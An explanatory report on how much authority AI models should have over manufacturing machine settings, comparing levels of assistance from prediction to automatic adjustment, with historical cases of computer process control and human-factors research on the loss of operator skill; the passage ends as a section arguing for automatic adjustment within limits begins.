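# How much authority should AI have over machine settings in manufacturing? From predicting quality to setting parameters with operator confirmation

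## The four levels of assistance and the work they change

The quality of a manufactured product depends on machine settings such as temperature and speed. In many plants, operators still choose these settings from experience. Manufacturers have begun to train AI models on past production records, and these models can estimate the quality that a given setting will yield. A plant may use the estimates only to check settings an operator has already picked, or it may let the model suggest settings, change them with the operator's consent, or change them without it. Engineers and researchers disagree about how much authority AI should have over the machine.

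At one of its plants, for example, the German plastics company REHAU makes edge bands, the plastic strips that cover the cut edges of furniture boards. A machine melts plastic granulate and extrudes it through an opening that shapes the strip. The strip must have the right dimensions, but Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2023) explain in *Assessing Model Requirements for Explainable AI* that checking them directly would take complicated and highly accurate laser scans. Operators therefore watch the pressure of the melt, which a sensor can easily measure. The right pressure depends on the material and the product's size and shape, and process engineers can usually find a range that gives acceptable dimensions.

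Eight parameters, or settings that the operator can adjust, regulate that pressure. On extruders generally, these include the speed of the screw that drives the melt forward and the temperatures of the heated zones along its path. The REHAU line also supplies many other sensor readings, mostly temperatures in different sections of the extruder. The eight parameters affect the pressure in a highly non-linear way, so the same adjustment can have a large effect in one state of the machine and hardly any in another. This makes an experienced operator valuable, and Heider and colleagues think it also makes the task suitable for a model that learns from data.

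### When quality slips

In most factories, operators or specialised inspectors judge whether the product is good. Cameras can take over part of this work where defects show on the surface. They are less useful for structural or chemical properties, which require laboratory tests. A person often still has to work out which setting to change.

An operator at REHAU who finds a defect can turn to a web tool that organizes the plant's existing knowledge as a tree. The operator clicks from a broad area down to the specific fault, with text and pictures at each stage, and then sees the common remedies with an estimate of how often each has worked. Operators report whether the remedy helped, and good reports make it more prominent for the next person with the same fault. If the problem persists, the operator asks a colleague on the next line, then the shift's team leader, and then a process engineer,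 who has the deepest knowledge of the process. Operators with ten or more years of experience rarely need to ask anyone, while newer ones often do.

All of this depends on having experienced people in the plant. Heider, Nordsieck and Hähner (2021), in *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, warned that losing qualified staff, for instance to retirement, can seriously threaten production, and that the strain is worse where few operators look after many different machines. Heider (2024), in *Towards Self-Explaining Assistance Systems in Tomorrow's Factories*, adds that a complex process can take months or years to learn, especially its rare cases, and that operators now have fewer colleagues and more machines each. A model trained on past runs could preserve some of the senior operators' experience after they leave. It could also use far more readings at once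 than a person can, and it would be less biased toward familiar settings.

### The layers between a model and a machine

Much of a factory already runs automatically without AI. In one heated zone of an extruder, for example, the operator gives the controller a target value, called a setpoint, for the temperature. A sensor measures the actual temperature. The controller, a device or program dedicated to this one job, raises or cuts the heater's power until the temperature matches the setpoint. Control in which measurements lead to changes with no person in between is called a closed loop.

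The controller holds the setpoint, but someone still has to choose it, and the argument over AI is about that choice. A model that used melt pressure readings to change the temperature and speed setpoints by itself would form a second closed loop around the controller's. From here on, "closed loop" means this outer loop, in which measurements lead to changes in settings.

Two kinds of protection can stand between such a model and the machine. The first is operating limits, which restrict a setting's value and how fast it may change. Engineers set these limits, and the control system enforces them outside the AI model. If engineers have capped a zone at 210 °C and the model outputs 230 °C, the control system rejects that value or reduces it to 210 °C, however confident the model's prediction. These limits keep each setting within its permitted range, but many combinations of permitted settings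 will still produce a strip of the wrong thickness.

An interlock is an independent protective function that stops or blocks a machine in a dangerous state, whatever the operator or the AI commands. A typical interlock on an extruder cuts the screw drive when the melt pressure gets dangerously high. It protects people and equipment but does not ensure product quality.

An alarm is weaker than either, because it leaves the response to a person. *Optimization paper production through digitalization by developing an assistance system* (Schroth, Hake and colleagues, 2022) describes a German paper mill where the control system raises warnings and alarms when sensor values cross thresholds the operators defined. So many arrive that operators have to decide which ones deserve attention.

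Models and controllers both depend on sensor data. In *Disentangling the Model Selection Tasks for Improved Explainability*, Heider (2025) lists the faults he and his industrial partners find in factory data, including unrealistic readings, heavy noise and sensors installed in the wrong place. If the same faulty reading feeds both the model and the controller, both will be wrong, and an operating limit will not help if the resulting setting is within bounds. An interlock with its own sensor is not affected by that faulty reading.

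### One pressure deviation at four levels

The 2021 workshop paper described an AI that proposes settings to operators, but it did not define levels of assistance or consider a particular factory. A longer preprint under the same title (2022) added both, and the peer-reviewed article of 2023 describes them in full. The researchers, Heider, Stegherr, Nordsieck and Hähner, have in mind a learning classifier system, a model made up of human-readable if-then rules learned from data, but the levels would fit any model that predicts quality. Ranked scales of automation have existed for decades, but this one is specific to machine settings.

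Suppose a new batch of granulate melts thinner than the last, and the extruder pressure starts to fall towards the bottom of its acceptable range.

At level 1, prediction, the operator thinks of a remedy, such as running the screw faster, and uses the model to predict its effect on quality before trying it. The operator proposes the setting, decides on it and enters it. Operators can compare the prediction with their own expectation before making the change, and the pressure reading afterwards shows which was right. This level gives little help to operators who don't know what to try, such as newcomers, who need help most.

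At level 2, suggestion, the model searches through combinations of the eight parameters and offers one or several, each with its predicted quality. One might raise the screw speed, while another leaves the speed alone and cools two of the zones. The operator still decides and enters the values, but to notice an error they have to judge settings they didn't devise. The search can also reach settings for which training data are scarce. There, as Heider points out, a model's predictions can be very noisy or simply uninformed, and the system may then propose a bad or even harmful setting. Operators at level 1 would seldom ask for predictions where data are so scarce, since people mostly ask about settings they would consider using.

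At level 3, confirmed setting, the model proposes a single setting and the operator accepts or refuses it. If the operator accepts, the system sends the new setpoints to the controllers. The operator is the last person who can catch an error before it affects the plastic, but the screen shows no alternatives to compare with the proposed setting.

In the 2023 article, the agent at this level is to "set a single parameterization and prompt the operator to confirm", which could mean that the machine changes before the operator answers. A refusal would then require undoing a change already under way. This report uses the stricter reading, in which no change reaches the controllers until the operator has confirmed it, so a refusal only causes a delay.

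At level 4, automatic adjustment, the model responds to the falling pressure by changing the settings without anyone reviewing the change first. Heider and colleagues give drops in product quality or process stability as examples of possible triggers. The model acts within any operating limits the engineers have set, and the operator supervises. If a change is bad, the operator finds out from the pressure display, an alarm or the product, and may be busy at another machine when it happens.

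Levels 1 to 3 are all advisory mode, meaning that the AI's output reaches the machine only through a person's action, whether that is a careful choice among alternatives or a single press of a button. Level 4 is closed-loop control, in which the output reaches the machine without that action.

At every level, how soon anyone notices an error also depends on when the result is measured. On an extruder, errors in pressure can be noticed quickly because a sensor reads it during the run. In the paper mill that Schroth and colleagues describe, each sensor gives a new value about every 5 to 15 seconds, but most measurements of paper quality come from a laboratory after the machine has finished a whole reel, with at most about 50 values a day for any one property. An operator who accepted a poor setting could therefore produce a lot of poor paper before learning of it. Their design is closest to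 level 2, with the software recommending actions and the operator making the final decision. They chose this partly because the software can only estimate the machine's situation, and partly because they did not want operators to stop thinking for themselves.

According to Heider and colleagues, operators at higher levels of assistance spend less effort on devising solutions and more on making physical adjustments, while keeping their supervisory responsibility. Heider says that almost all industrial machines need someone to make some of the adjustments in the hardware itself, so even at level 4 an operator may have to correct the pressure deviation by hand. He expects fully autonomous control to take quite some time, both for this reason and because plants have not collected the data that the more complex cases require.

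The change also affects the people whom operators call for help. A team leader has less work if the agent resolves some of the operators' questions, but more if its advice is poor and the team leader has to sort out the resulting problems. Data scientists, who previously had no part in troubleshooting, take on a permanent role selecting the training data, checking that the sensor readings are correct and deciding which machines can share a model. In the article's description of the roles, they are ultimately responsible if the agent performs badly. Some of the responsibility for good settings therefore moves from the shop floor to an office that may serve several plants.

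### What a higher level requires

Heider and colleagues make the level of assistance depend on the maturity of the agent, its predictive power and the trust of the stakeholders, meaning everyone with an interest in the line, from operators to managers. They set no thresholds for these conditions. Predictive power is the easiest to measure, since a data scientist can compare predictions with measured pressures from runs that the model has not seen. They don't define maturity, which presumably includes how long and under how many conditions the agent has worked. Trust can grow or collapse without any change in the model's accuracy, so a plant could have an accurate model that nobody uses or a popular one that predicts badly. Heider reports that in industry generally, both prospective users and managers expect AI to assist people and not to take over fully.

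A plant can raise the level of assistance on some machines before others. Where a part of the line is neither sensitive nor prone to serious damage, a wider range of settings is acceptable, stakeholders will scrutinise the agent less, and it can reach a higher level earlier. Machines that have had digital records and well-calibrated sensors for years are also good candidates for an early move. On a machine that ran on analogue controls until recently, the engineers may not know which sensors they lack or how much the readings vary with the seasons. The Austrian research promotion agency FFG describes a project on self-learning assistance for extrusion that became possible only once the industrial partner, Pipelife, had finished digitising its production facilities.

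The argument also applies to different conditions on a single machine. In some learning classifier systems, each rule has its own accuracy estimate, and Heider and colleagues note that a model which is mediocre overall can still help operators in the situations it fits well. A plant could in principle allow level 3 for a familiar product and only level 1 for a new material, although the article does not propose this.

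The article proposes the four levels, without testing them, for a system that REHAU planned to pilot. Its evidence comes from interviews with staff about the explanations they would want. A year later, Heider still listed trials on factory data among the next steps for SupRB, the rule-learning system he had developed to meet those wishes. The most recent account, *How to Design an LCS to Create Explainable AI Models* (Heider, 2025), reports that SupRB has since produced effective models for the REHAU setting, with lower prediction errors than a wide range of mainstream methods, and that the stakeholders largely confirmed that explanations increased their trust. It gives no error figures for the factory and does not report that any of the four levels has run in production.

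## The case for giving the AI more authority in steps

A plant can treat the four levels as a sequence, starting a new model at prediction or suggestion and giving it more authority once its record is good enough. The plant doesn't have to decide at the outset whether the AI will ever run the machine alone. Heider and colleagues lean toward this approach, tying the level of assistance to the agent's maturity and the stakeholders' trust.

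Giving the AI authority in steps lets a plant learn about the model while a person still acts on its proposals. In the extruder example, a level 2 model proposes a remedy whenever the melt pressure drifts. Before the trial, the data scientist could test the model only on old runs, in which operators had chosen every setting. After six months at level 2, the plant has results for settings the model chose, the kind that levels 3 and 4 will depend on. It also has a list of proposals that operators refused, which can reveal weaknesses in the model.

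Mistakes do little harm during those months. If a sensor fails and the model proposes cooling a zone far below its usual temperature, an attentive operator ignores the proposal, someone repairs the sensor, and the plant loses a few minutes. At level 4, the same fault could produce scrap until somebody noticed. Operators also learn which situations the model handles well. They need this knowledge to supervise it later, and they would have little chance to gain it if the plant switched the model straight to automatic.

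A higher level need not be permanent. When a plant changes its granulate supplier or fits a new screw, it can return the model to level 2 until the predictions are accurate again. Each move up is easier to justify because the plant can soon reverse a wrong decision. But keeping this option costs money, because the plant has to maintain its manual controls and have operators who still know how to use them.

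People who hold this view also have a reason to let the AI go beyond suggestions, which help only when someone has time to act on them. An operator running several machines may not have time to make a small correction every ten minutes.

### Operating guides in 1959

The idea is about as old as computer control. By the 1950s, refineries and chemical plants had automatic controllers, and operators chose the setpoints. *How To Plan Computer Control* (Phister, 1959) explained how a plant could hand that choice to a computer. Phister had a commercial interest in the idea, since he was director of engineering at the company that made the RW-300, a digital computer for process control. A complete system cost $200,000 to $300,000.

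Engineers built the RW-300's model partly by fitting equations to records of past operation, although the computer was not an AI system in today's sense. One equation gave the operating profit: the value of the products minus the cost of raw materials and any running costs that depended on the settings. Others expressed limits, such as the highest pressure a reactor could stand. The hardest equations to derive related the product's characteristics to everything that affected them. The computer would measure the conditions nobody could control, such as the composition of the raw material, and solve for the setpoints that gave the most profit within the limits. The existing controllers would then apply those setpoints and continue to handle rapid fluctuations.

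Phister considered a cheaper arrangement, in which a separate computer worked out a table of advice for the operators. He thought it unsatisfactory for complicated processes, because raw materials and other outside conditions often changed several times a day, and sometimes every hour or minute. A table covering all the combinations would be too cumbersome to use. He wanted the computer connected to the process, but still wanted it to begin by giving advice.

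In the first weeks, the computer would only read and log the instruments, so that engineers could find wiring faults. It would then run the full control program but print "operating guides" instead of adjusting the process. For days or weeks, the operators would examine the guides and make the adjustments themselves. Engineers could also manipulate the inputs to simulate emergencies and check how the computer responded. Once the operators and engineers were confident, they would connect the outputs to the controllers one at a time and watch what happened. This sequence goes from level 2 to level 4 without a confirmation stage.

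Phister also planned for returning control to the operators. If the computer suddenly lost its connection, auxiliary devices would hold the setpoints where they were, and the operators would take over. He expected this to happen perhaps every couple of months, too rarely to keep operators in practice, so he wanted plants to drill them regularly in running the process without the computer.

Six months later, Freilich (1959), who worked for Burroughs, another computer maker, used the term "operating guides" in *Process Computer Control* for something more modest. His guides were quantities that operators could not read from an instrument, such as yields, heat balances and the rate at which a process consumed its catalyst. The computer calculated them from temperatures, pressures and flows while there was still time to respond, and the operator used them to reset the controllers. These guides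 did not recommend a setting or predict the effect of a change, so they gave less help than even level 1.

The first trial that Freilich knew of took place early in 1956. DuPont and Burroughs linked a chemical process at Niagara Falls by telephone line to a computer in Philadelphia, which used about ten measurements to calculate values such as yield and material losses. It was a temporary experiment to test whether a computer could keep up with a running process.

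Freilich saw two advantages in leaving the operator between the computer and the controllers. If the computer failed, the process would be no worse off than it had been without one. Many of the planned installations would also yield data on how the process behaved, which engineers could later use as a basis for automatic control. He added that some of the computers that calculated guides could also change the setpoints themselves, once the plant had enough data and confidence.

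The list of installations published with Freilich's article includes plants at different stages of handing control to a computer. At Esso's refinery in Baton Rouge, a computer read 160 variables on a catalytic cracking unit, one per second, and printed 27 guides on a log sheet. Esso was studying closed-loop control but had not yet adopted it. Riverside Cement in California planned to use an RW-300 computer first to calculate the right mix of rock and the cheapest way to quarry and haul it. The company hoped eventually to run almost the whole plant automatically.

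### Port Arthur

Texaco's refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, already had a computer adjusting a unit's controls directly. The computer, an RW-300, took readings from 110 sources, evaluated them against a mathematical model of the unit, and changed the setpoints of pneumatic controllers on 16 streams. It also checked its own accuracy and printed out any readings that were off specification. Texaco had spent two and a half years on a feasibility study. According to the list published with Freilich's article, the project cost about $200,000 more than conventional instruments would have, on a unit worth $4 million. It was expected to raise efficiency by 6 to 10 per cent and to save $75,000 a year through longer catalyst life.

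These were forecasts from the system's first months. The Computer History Museum's photograph caption, *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas*, says the system did increase efficiency and reduce the cost of replacing catalyst, but gives no figures. The sources disagree on the start date and the process. The 1959 list says the computer had been running since "late in 1959", which cannot be right in a July issue, while McMahon's *Remembering Simon Ramo, PhD, forefather of modern industrial process control* dates the start of closed-loop control to 15 March. McMahon calls the process isomerization, and the other two sources call it polymerization.

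None of the three sources mentions a period at Port Arthur when the computer printed guides, but the supplier's director of engineering had recommended one that January. The refinery is therefore weak evidence that giving the computer authority in steps helped, though it is good evidence that a computer could choose setpoints in 1959.

### A computer that lost its authority

In the 1960s, International Paper began installing the IBM 1800, a process-control computer, in many of its mills. Richardson, who was an engineer there, describes it in *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* The 1800 changed the setpoints of the mill's analog controllers, which is level 4, but did not move valves or motors. When Richardson first saw the knobs turning by themselves, it spooked him a little. He says some of the computer's optimising routines were successful, but operators often ran the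 processes manually, and the 1800 became little more than a data-gathering device.

Richardson does not say why the operators took over from the computer. They may have distrusted it, or its routines may have stopped matching the machines as the mills changed. Either way, the mills could take authority back without stopping production because they still had the analog controllers and people who could run them. This supports the claim that a plant can reverse a step, but a plant learns little from returning to manual operation unless somebody records the reason.

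International Paper did later build a mill that could not return to manual control. It first tried minicomputers connected directly to the valves, but these failed regularly because vibration shook circuit boards loose and chemicals in the air corroded the connectors. Whenever the computer was down, a mill had to add an extra operator, and one mill was a four-hour drive from the engineers who could restart its computer. The company then changed to a much more expensive computer built to military specifications, and its engineers worked out how to run two as a pair, so that one could take over from the other without disturbing the process. In 1981 it opened a mill in Mansfield, Louisiana, with no manual back-up, so the mill would stop if the computers did.

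According to Richardson, the first of these military-grade computers were essentially digital replacements for analog controllers, so the computer at Mansfield may not have chosen settings. Mansfield does show what a plant needs once it gives up the manual option. The company had to pay for a second computer and software to switch between the two, whereas Phister's design could fall back on an operator.

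### From recommendations to control today

Google gave an AI system more authority over data-centre cooling in two steps. In 2016 it reported on a system, developed with its subsidiary DeepMind, that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators decided whether to apply them. In 2018 it announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres, while operators supervised and could take over at any time.

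Google said the change grew out of feedback from the operators. They had learned some useful practices from the AI's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. By Google's own figures, energy savings under direct control averaged about 30 per cent, having risen from about 12 per cent as the system gathered more data.

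Google's reason resembles Phister's objection to printed tables, that a person can't keep up with the advice even if it is good. Cooling is an easier case than most manufacturing because a data centre can meter its energy use and temperatures continuously, so a bad change shows up quickly. The paper mill that Schroth and colleagues describe has to wait for laboratory results.

Sight Machine (2026), a vendor of factory software, announced groups of AI agents at the Hannover Messe trade fair in April. Each agent is a program that pursues an objective set by the plant, such as fewer defects or higher throughput, and the agents work together to balance these objectives. They start by analysing production and recommending settings to the operations team, for instance when a line changes to a different product or raw material. Once the agents have proved capable and reliable, the manufacturer can,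 at its own pace, let them control specific settings or steps directly.

This follows Phister's sequence, and giving agents control of "specific settings" resembles his connecting one output at a time. Sight Machine was previewing the product, planned to release it more widely later in 2026, and reported no results from any plant. It also did not say how reliable the agents must be before a manufacturer gives them control, or who should judge that.

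The RW-300 ran the same calculation whether it printed its results or sent them to the controllers, so the weeks of printed guides tested the program that would later run the process. Sight Machine's agents, however, can write new analysis tools for themselves, within permissions that the manufacturer sets. If an agent does this after its trial, the system that was tested is partly different from the one now in use. A plant could freeze the tools before it grants the agent control, and return to having it only recommend settings whenever the tools change.

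### What a good record proves

The main objection to the stepwise view is that success at one level may not be evidence for the next. Suppose the extruder's model makes 200 proposals at level 2. Operators accept 180, all of which turn out well, and refuse 20. These good results depended on the operators' decisions as well as the model's proposals. At level 4 the machine would have carried out all 200. Anywhere from 0 to 20 of the refused proposals could have been bad, and the plant can't tell how many because nobody tried those settings.

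Automatic control can also fail in ways that don't occur when a person makes the changes. Freilich warned that many processes respond only after a long delay, which makes them hard to optimise automatically without causing instability. If a model raises the screw speed and detects no effect yet, it may raise the speed again, then have to reverse both changes when the pressure overshoots. An experienced operator given the same two proposals would wait after the first. The level 2 record would then show one sensible proposal and one that the operator ignored, with no sign that the model could make the pressure swing up and down.

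Another difficulty is that a trial of days or weeks, like the one Phister proposed, will miss most rare conditions. Phister himself told plants to expect circumstances nobody had anticipated.

Supporters of the stepwise view can partly answer this objection by calling for better records. The plant can log every proposal, what the operator did instead and why, and ask a process engineer to review the refusals. The engineer can then have some of the refused proposals that look harmless tried under supervision, to estimate how many were really bad.

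A better reply from advocates of stepwise authority is to make the next level small enough to serve as its own test. The plant might let the model adjust a single zone temperature by up to two degrees during the day shift, while the operator keeps control of the other seven parameters. The trial would then give direct evidence about level 4, including any tendency to overcorrect, and the operating limits would keep mistakes small. On this view, a good record at level 2 justifies only a limited trial of automatic adjustment, with its length determined statistically.

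The reply is weaker where settings interact, as they can on the REHAU line. There the model could pass a separate trial for each of the eight parameters and still do badly when it moves them all together. A plant would have to add each parameter to those already under the model's control, keep the limits tight each time, and allow for problems that might appear only when the last one is added.

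## The case for leaving every decision to the operator

Some engineers would stop this sequence before its last step. They think AI in production should inform operators and propose settings, but a person should decide on each change. Levels 1 and 2 fit this view. Level 3 fits it only if operators think about a proposal before they confirm it, and they may not.

Supporters of leaving every decision to the operator argue that operators know things no sensor records, that a bad setting has physical consequences, and that some AI models give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. Better sensors or models might address these objections. Supporters also argue that somebody has to be able to take over when the automation fails, and that operators lose this ability if they stop making decisions. This argument gets stronger as AI improves, because operators then have less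 to do.

### What the operator knows

A model can use only what the plant measures. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Dave Strobhar, who founded a consultancy on operator performance, describes watching two operators deal with equipment failures on the same type of unit. Both worked with advanced process control, software that uses a model of the process to change setpoints automatically. When the belt broke on a cooling fan, one operator realised that the software would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed, and adjusted its model by hand to hold the feed steady during the repair. The unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. In the other failure, the feed rate fell and the operator could say only that the software had done it.

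The software had a temperature reading but no information about the belt. A sensor on the belt would fix that, but a plant can't put sensors on everything that might matter. For *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing*, Edwards, Bauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed people at 28 companies and other organisations, from NASA to small electronics manufacturers. They found that experts keep most of the valuable trade knowledge in their heads, and that written records of it can go out of date as materials and methods change. A model trained on REHAU's past runs would learn which settings the senior operators chose, but not what they saw or heard before choosing them.

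But the first operator in Strobhar's example let the software make the routine changes and understood it well enough to step in, so the example doesn't show that operators should make every decision.

### Physical consequences and varying answers

An office worker can discard a bad answer from a chatbot. But TechTarget, a publisher of technology news, points out that a bad recommendation in a factory can affect equipment, safety and downtime. For now, it sees more value in AI agents that coordinate the work around machines, for example by checking whether a spare part is in stock, than in agents that control the machines. The possible harm depends on the process, since a bad setting on an edge-band line mostly produces scrap, while one on a chemical reactor could cause far more harm.

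Aron Semle is chief technology officer at HighByte, which sells software for organising factory data. At the Hannover Messe in 2026, he described AI as an assistant to the person who decides. IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?* reports that HighByte's AI agent can run in manual, assisted or autonomous mode. In assisted mode, the agent proposes changes that cover about 80 per cent of the configuration work, and a person accepts or rejects each one. Semle said of the autonomous mode, "I don't think we're totally ready for it."

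The article bases this caution on the fact that a large language model asked the same question a thousand times will give at least one answer that is different and probably wrong. The number is an illustration, not a measurement. HighByte sponsored the article, but a vendor has little to gain from saying that one of its own features isn't ready. The agent also doesn't choose machine settings; it sets up data pipelines, which carry machine data to other software.

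A language model can give different answers to the same input, which is a good reason to keep it away from setpoints, but many quality models don't have this problem. Once trained, a rule-based model like Heider's always gives the same prediction for the same readings. Any error will recur with those readings, so engineers can find it by testing. The model's search for better settings may use random numbers, but engineers can set those in advance.

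### What companies do in 2026

TechTarget supports its position with an unnamed 2026 qualitative study of industrial AI adoption. The description matches *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Olsson, 2026), which is based on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. Seven of the companies used AI in production only as an assistant that helped developers write, debug or explain code. Four let agents carry out narrow tasks such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and one ran several agents together. No participant reported production use of AI that built complete software from a general request.

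In four companies, the experimental systems could do more than the ones in daily use. One of these companies, which worked under safety regulations, was testing a group of agents that assessed the risks of malfunctions. Safety work required documented limits on a tool's behaviour, which the company could not provide for agents whose output varied. All four companies that used agents for narrow tasks had a person check the results, and one safety-regulated company required two people to review code.

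Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues trace the gap between experiment and daily use to two problems. The agents lack information that the company's own developers have, and nobody has an automatic way to show that an agent's output does what the company intended. Missing information is also a problem for machine settings, as the broken belt shows. Checking the output is easier in a factory, because a plant can measure whether a new setting produced a good strip.

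The researchers recruited through professional networks, which favoured people already aware of AI, and seven of the 12 companies were large. Their findings are also about software development, so they are only indirect evidence on who should choose a machine's settings. They do show that reviewers become a bottleneck as agents produce more, and the same problem applies to an operator who has to approve small corrections on several machines.

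In safety-critical work, people interviewed by Edwards and colleagues used AI to generate candidate solutions, and experienced engineers made the final decision. In other work, some companies had already automated more. An engineer at Saunders Electronics, a contract manufacturer, said that automatic optimisation of machine programs was saving time and that the company trusted it in daily production. The researchers expect companies to automate more as trust and verification improve. Many people who now want a person to decide therefore seem open to changing their minds if the technology improves.

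### Dow's trial of an AI adviser

The chemical company Dow tested an AI adviser called AVA on a couple of processes. AspenTech makes both AVA and DMC3, the advanced process control software that AVA explains. In a demonstration, a user asks AVA about a refinery unit that is running below its target feed of 25,000 barrels a day. AVA takes a snapshot of the controller's state, simulates changes to different variables, and ranks the options by how close each comes to the target. Heiko Claussen of AspenTech said AVA relies on simulation because a language model asked to explain the controller would make something up.

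Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, told Chemical Processing that the results were mixed. When Dow's DMC3 experts questioned AVA about a live process, they learned little more than they could see in their existing monitoring tools. Ashcraft thinks operators and newer engineers would benefit most, but Dow has not given AVA to its operators or less experienced support staff because it costs too much for the value it currently delivers. The trial therefore did not test whether AVA would help them.

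Ashcraft also worries that an operator might carry out a recommendation without knowing what caused the problem. A unit may underperform because a heat exchanger is restricting it, an instrument is plugging up or the feed has changed. An adjustment that suits one of these causes could do harm downstream if the problem has a different cause. He said operators who can't explain what they see are obliged to turn the software off, because their job is to keep the plant safe and running.

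At Dow, DMC3 already makes routine changes, so operators do not make every decision. Ashcraft is concerned with the decisions that people still make. An operator who accepts AVA's top-ranked option without understanding it has formally made the decision but contributed no knowledge to it.

### How operators lose the ability to take over

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, is the classic account of how automation affects skill. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to automate their work, but leave them the tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. Operators then have to watch the automatic system and either take over when it fails or call someone who can.

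Taking over requires manual skill. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while beginners overshoot and have to keep correcting. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched the process for a long time may control it like a beginner. The expert would also be taking over when something had gone wrong and the process needed more skill than usual.

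Taking over also requires two kinds of knowledge. To fix an unfamiliar fault, operators have to understand how the process behaves, which they learn by trying things and seeing the results. Classroom teaching alone doesn't replace that experience. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on people who had learned under manual control, and that later generations would lack their skills. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. In manually controlled plants, they might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

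Watching is difficult too. Even a motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. A plant can use an alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. And if the plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, an operator has no sound basis for judging whether a particular decision is right.

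The most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice. Phister told plants to drill their operators for failures he expected every couple of months, and a system that fails once in five years would leave operators far less prepared. Strobhar has seen operators lose skill through lack of practice in plants with advanced process control, and one operator told him that the software "makes good operators better and bad operators worse."

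Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Where stopping the process is simple and cheap, she thought automatic shutdown was the straightforward response to a failure. This applies to many manufacturing machines. If a plant can stop an extrusion line safely, with some material lost as scrap, it needs someone who can find good settings while the model is out of service, but not someone who can rescue the line within seconds. Without that person, production will have to wait.

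Her argument also counts against taking advice from a computer. Operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking a problem through. She added that if operators only carry out the computer's instructions, a device could do that more reliably. A level 3 operator who confirms every proposal without thinking is in nearly the same position, so operators can lose their skill even when the plant requires them to confirm each decision.

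### Where the costs appear

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and did not measure how these problems grow with the amount of automation. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tried to measure this in 2014 with a meta-analysis, which combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They rated the degree of automation as higher if the system did more of the work within a stage or also took over later stages.

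Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of +1 means a measure rises with every increase in automation, −1 means it falls with every increase, and 0 means it has no consistent direction. As long as the automation worked, performance improved with the degree of automation (+0.51) and workload tended to fall (−0.24). When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more of it did worse (−0.34). Their situation awareness, or knowledge of what the process was doing, also tended to be lower (−0.29).

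Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. The results behind the averages varied considerably. Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no difference and two found a gain. The correlations show only how consistently a measure rose or fell, so a plant can't use them to estimate how much worse its operators would perform.

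The drawbacks were greatest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, more automation was correlated with better routine performance (+0.68) and worse manual performance after a breakdown (−0.90). However, the meta-analysis's results table has data on manual performance for only two of the six.

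Level 1 stays on the analysis side of this boundary, while levels 2 and 3 cross it because the AI proposes the settings. If this mapping is right, much of the loss of operators' skills may come with the move from level 1 to level 2, well before a plant stops requiring operators to confirm settings. Having AI propose and operators decide may therefore already weaken the skills that supporters of this arrangement want to protect.

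Operators probably keep more of their skill by comparing options and entering the values by hand at level 2 than by pressing a button at level 3. The researchers advise plants to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if a return to manual work is a serious concern. A plant could go further and have operators write down their own remedy before the screen shows the model's proposals. That would take time, but they would keep practising work the model would otherwise do for them.

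### Trained operators in realistic control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the meta-analysis applies to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In one, airline pilots performed better with more automation, as long as the automation worked. In another, air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure. The other two used military personnel, and one group did worse at routine work with more automation. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found a loss.

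Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then analysed an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. The operators worked through realistic procedures in a simulator of a whole power plant, with computer assistance ranging from none to extensive. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the meta-analysis. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

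Wickens and colleagues replied in the same issue. Their most important objection is that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation, whereas in this case a valve in the plant stuck. The computer system kept working, so operators with more help could be expected to cope at least as well as the others. On an extruder, the equivalent would be a heater that fails while the model is still giving good advice, and the lumberjack effect would concern a model that goes offline or gives bad advice.

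They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important but not whether they knew the current values. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and with only eight crews in each condition, it could have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt further removed from the process as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the question remains open for complex workplaces, a more modest claim than the meta-analysis had made.

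Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They returned to the dispute over the valve in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which uses three aviation safety events to argue against defining automation failure too narrowly. A factory has to prepare for failures of both its equipment and its model. More automation may help operators when a heater breaks but leave them worse off when the model fails. If so, both groups of researchers could be right about the cases they studied.

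Neither side has tested Bainbridge's claim about the next generation. The nuclear crews were already licensed, and most of the people in the meta-analysis were students who had learned a laboratory task for the experiment. Experiments on what operators notice during a simulator session can't show how well someone will choose settings after ten years of choosing from a model's proposals, particularly someone who joined the plant after the model was installed.

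## The case for automatic adjustment within fixed limits

Other engineers think a plant that uses AI only for advice loses much of the benefit AI could bring, because people can't act on the advice often enough. They favour level 4, with operating limits on the AI.

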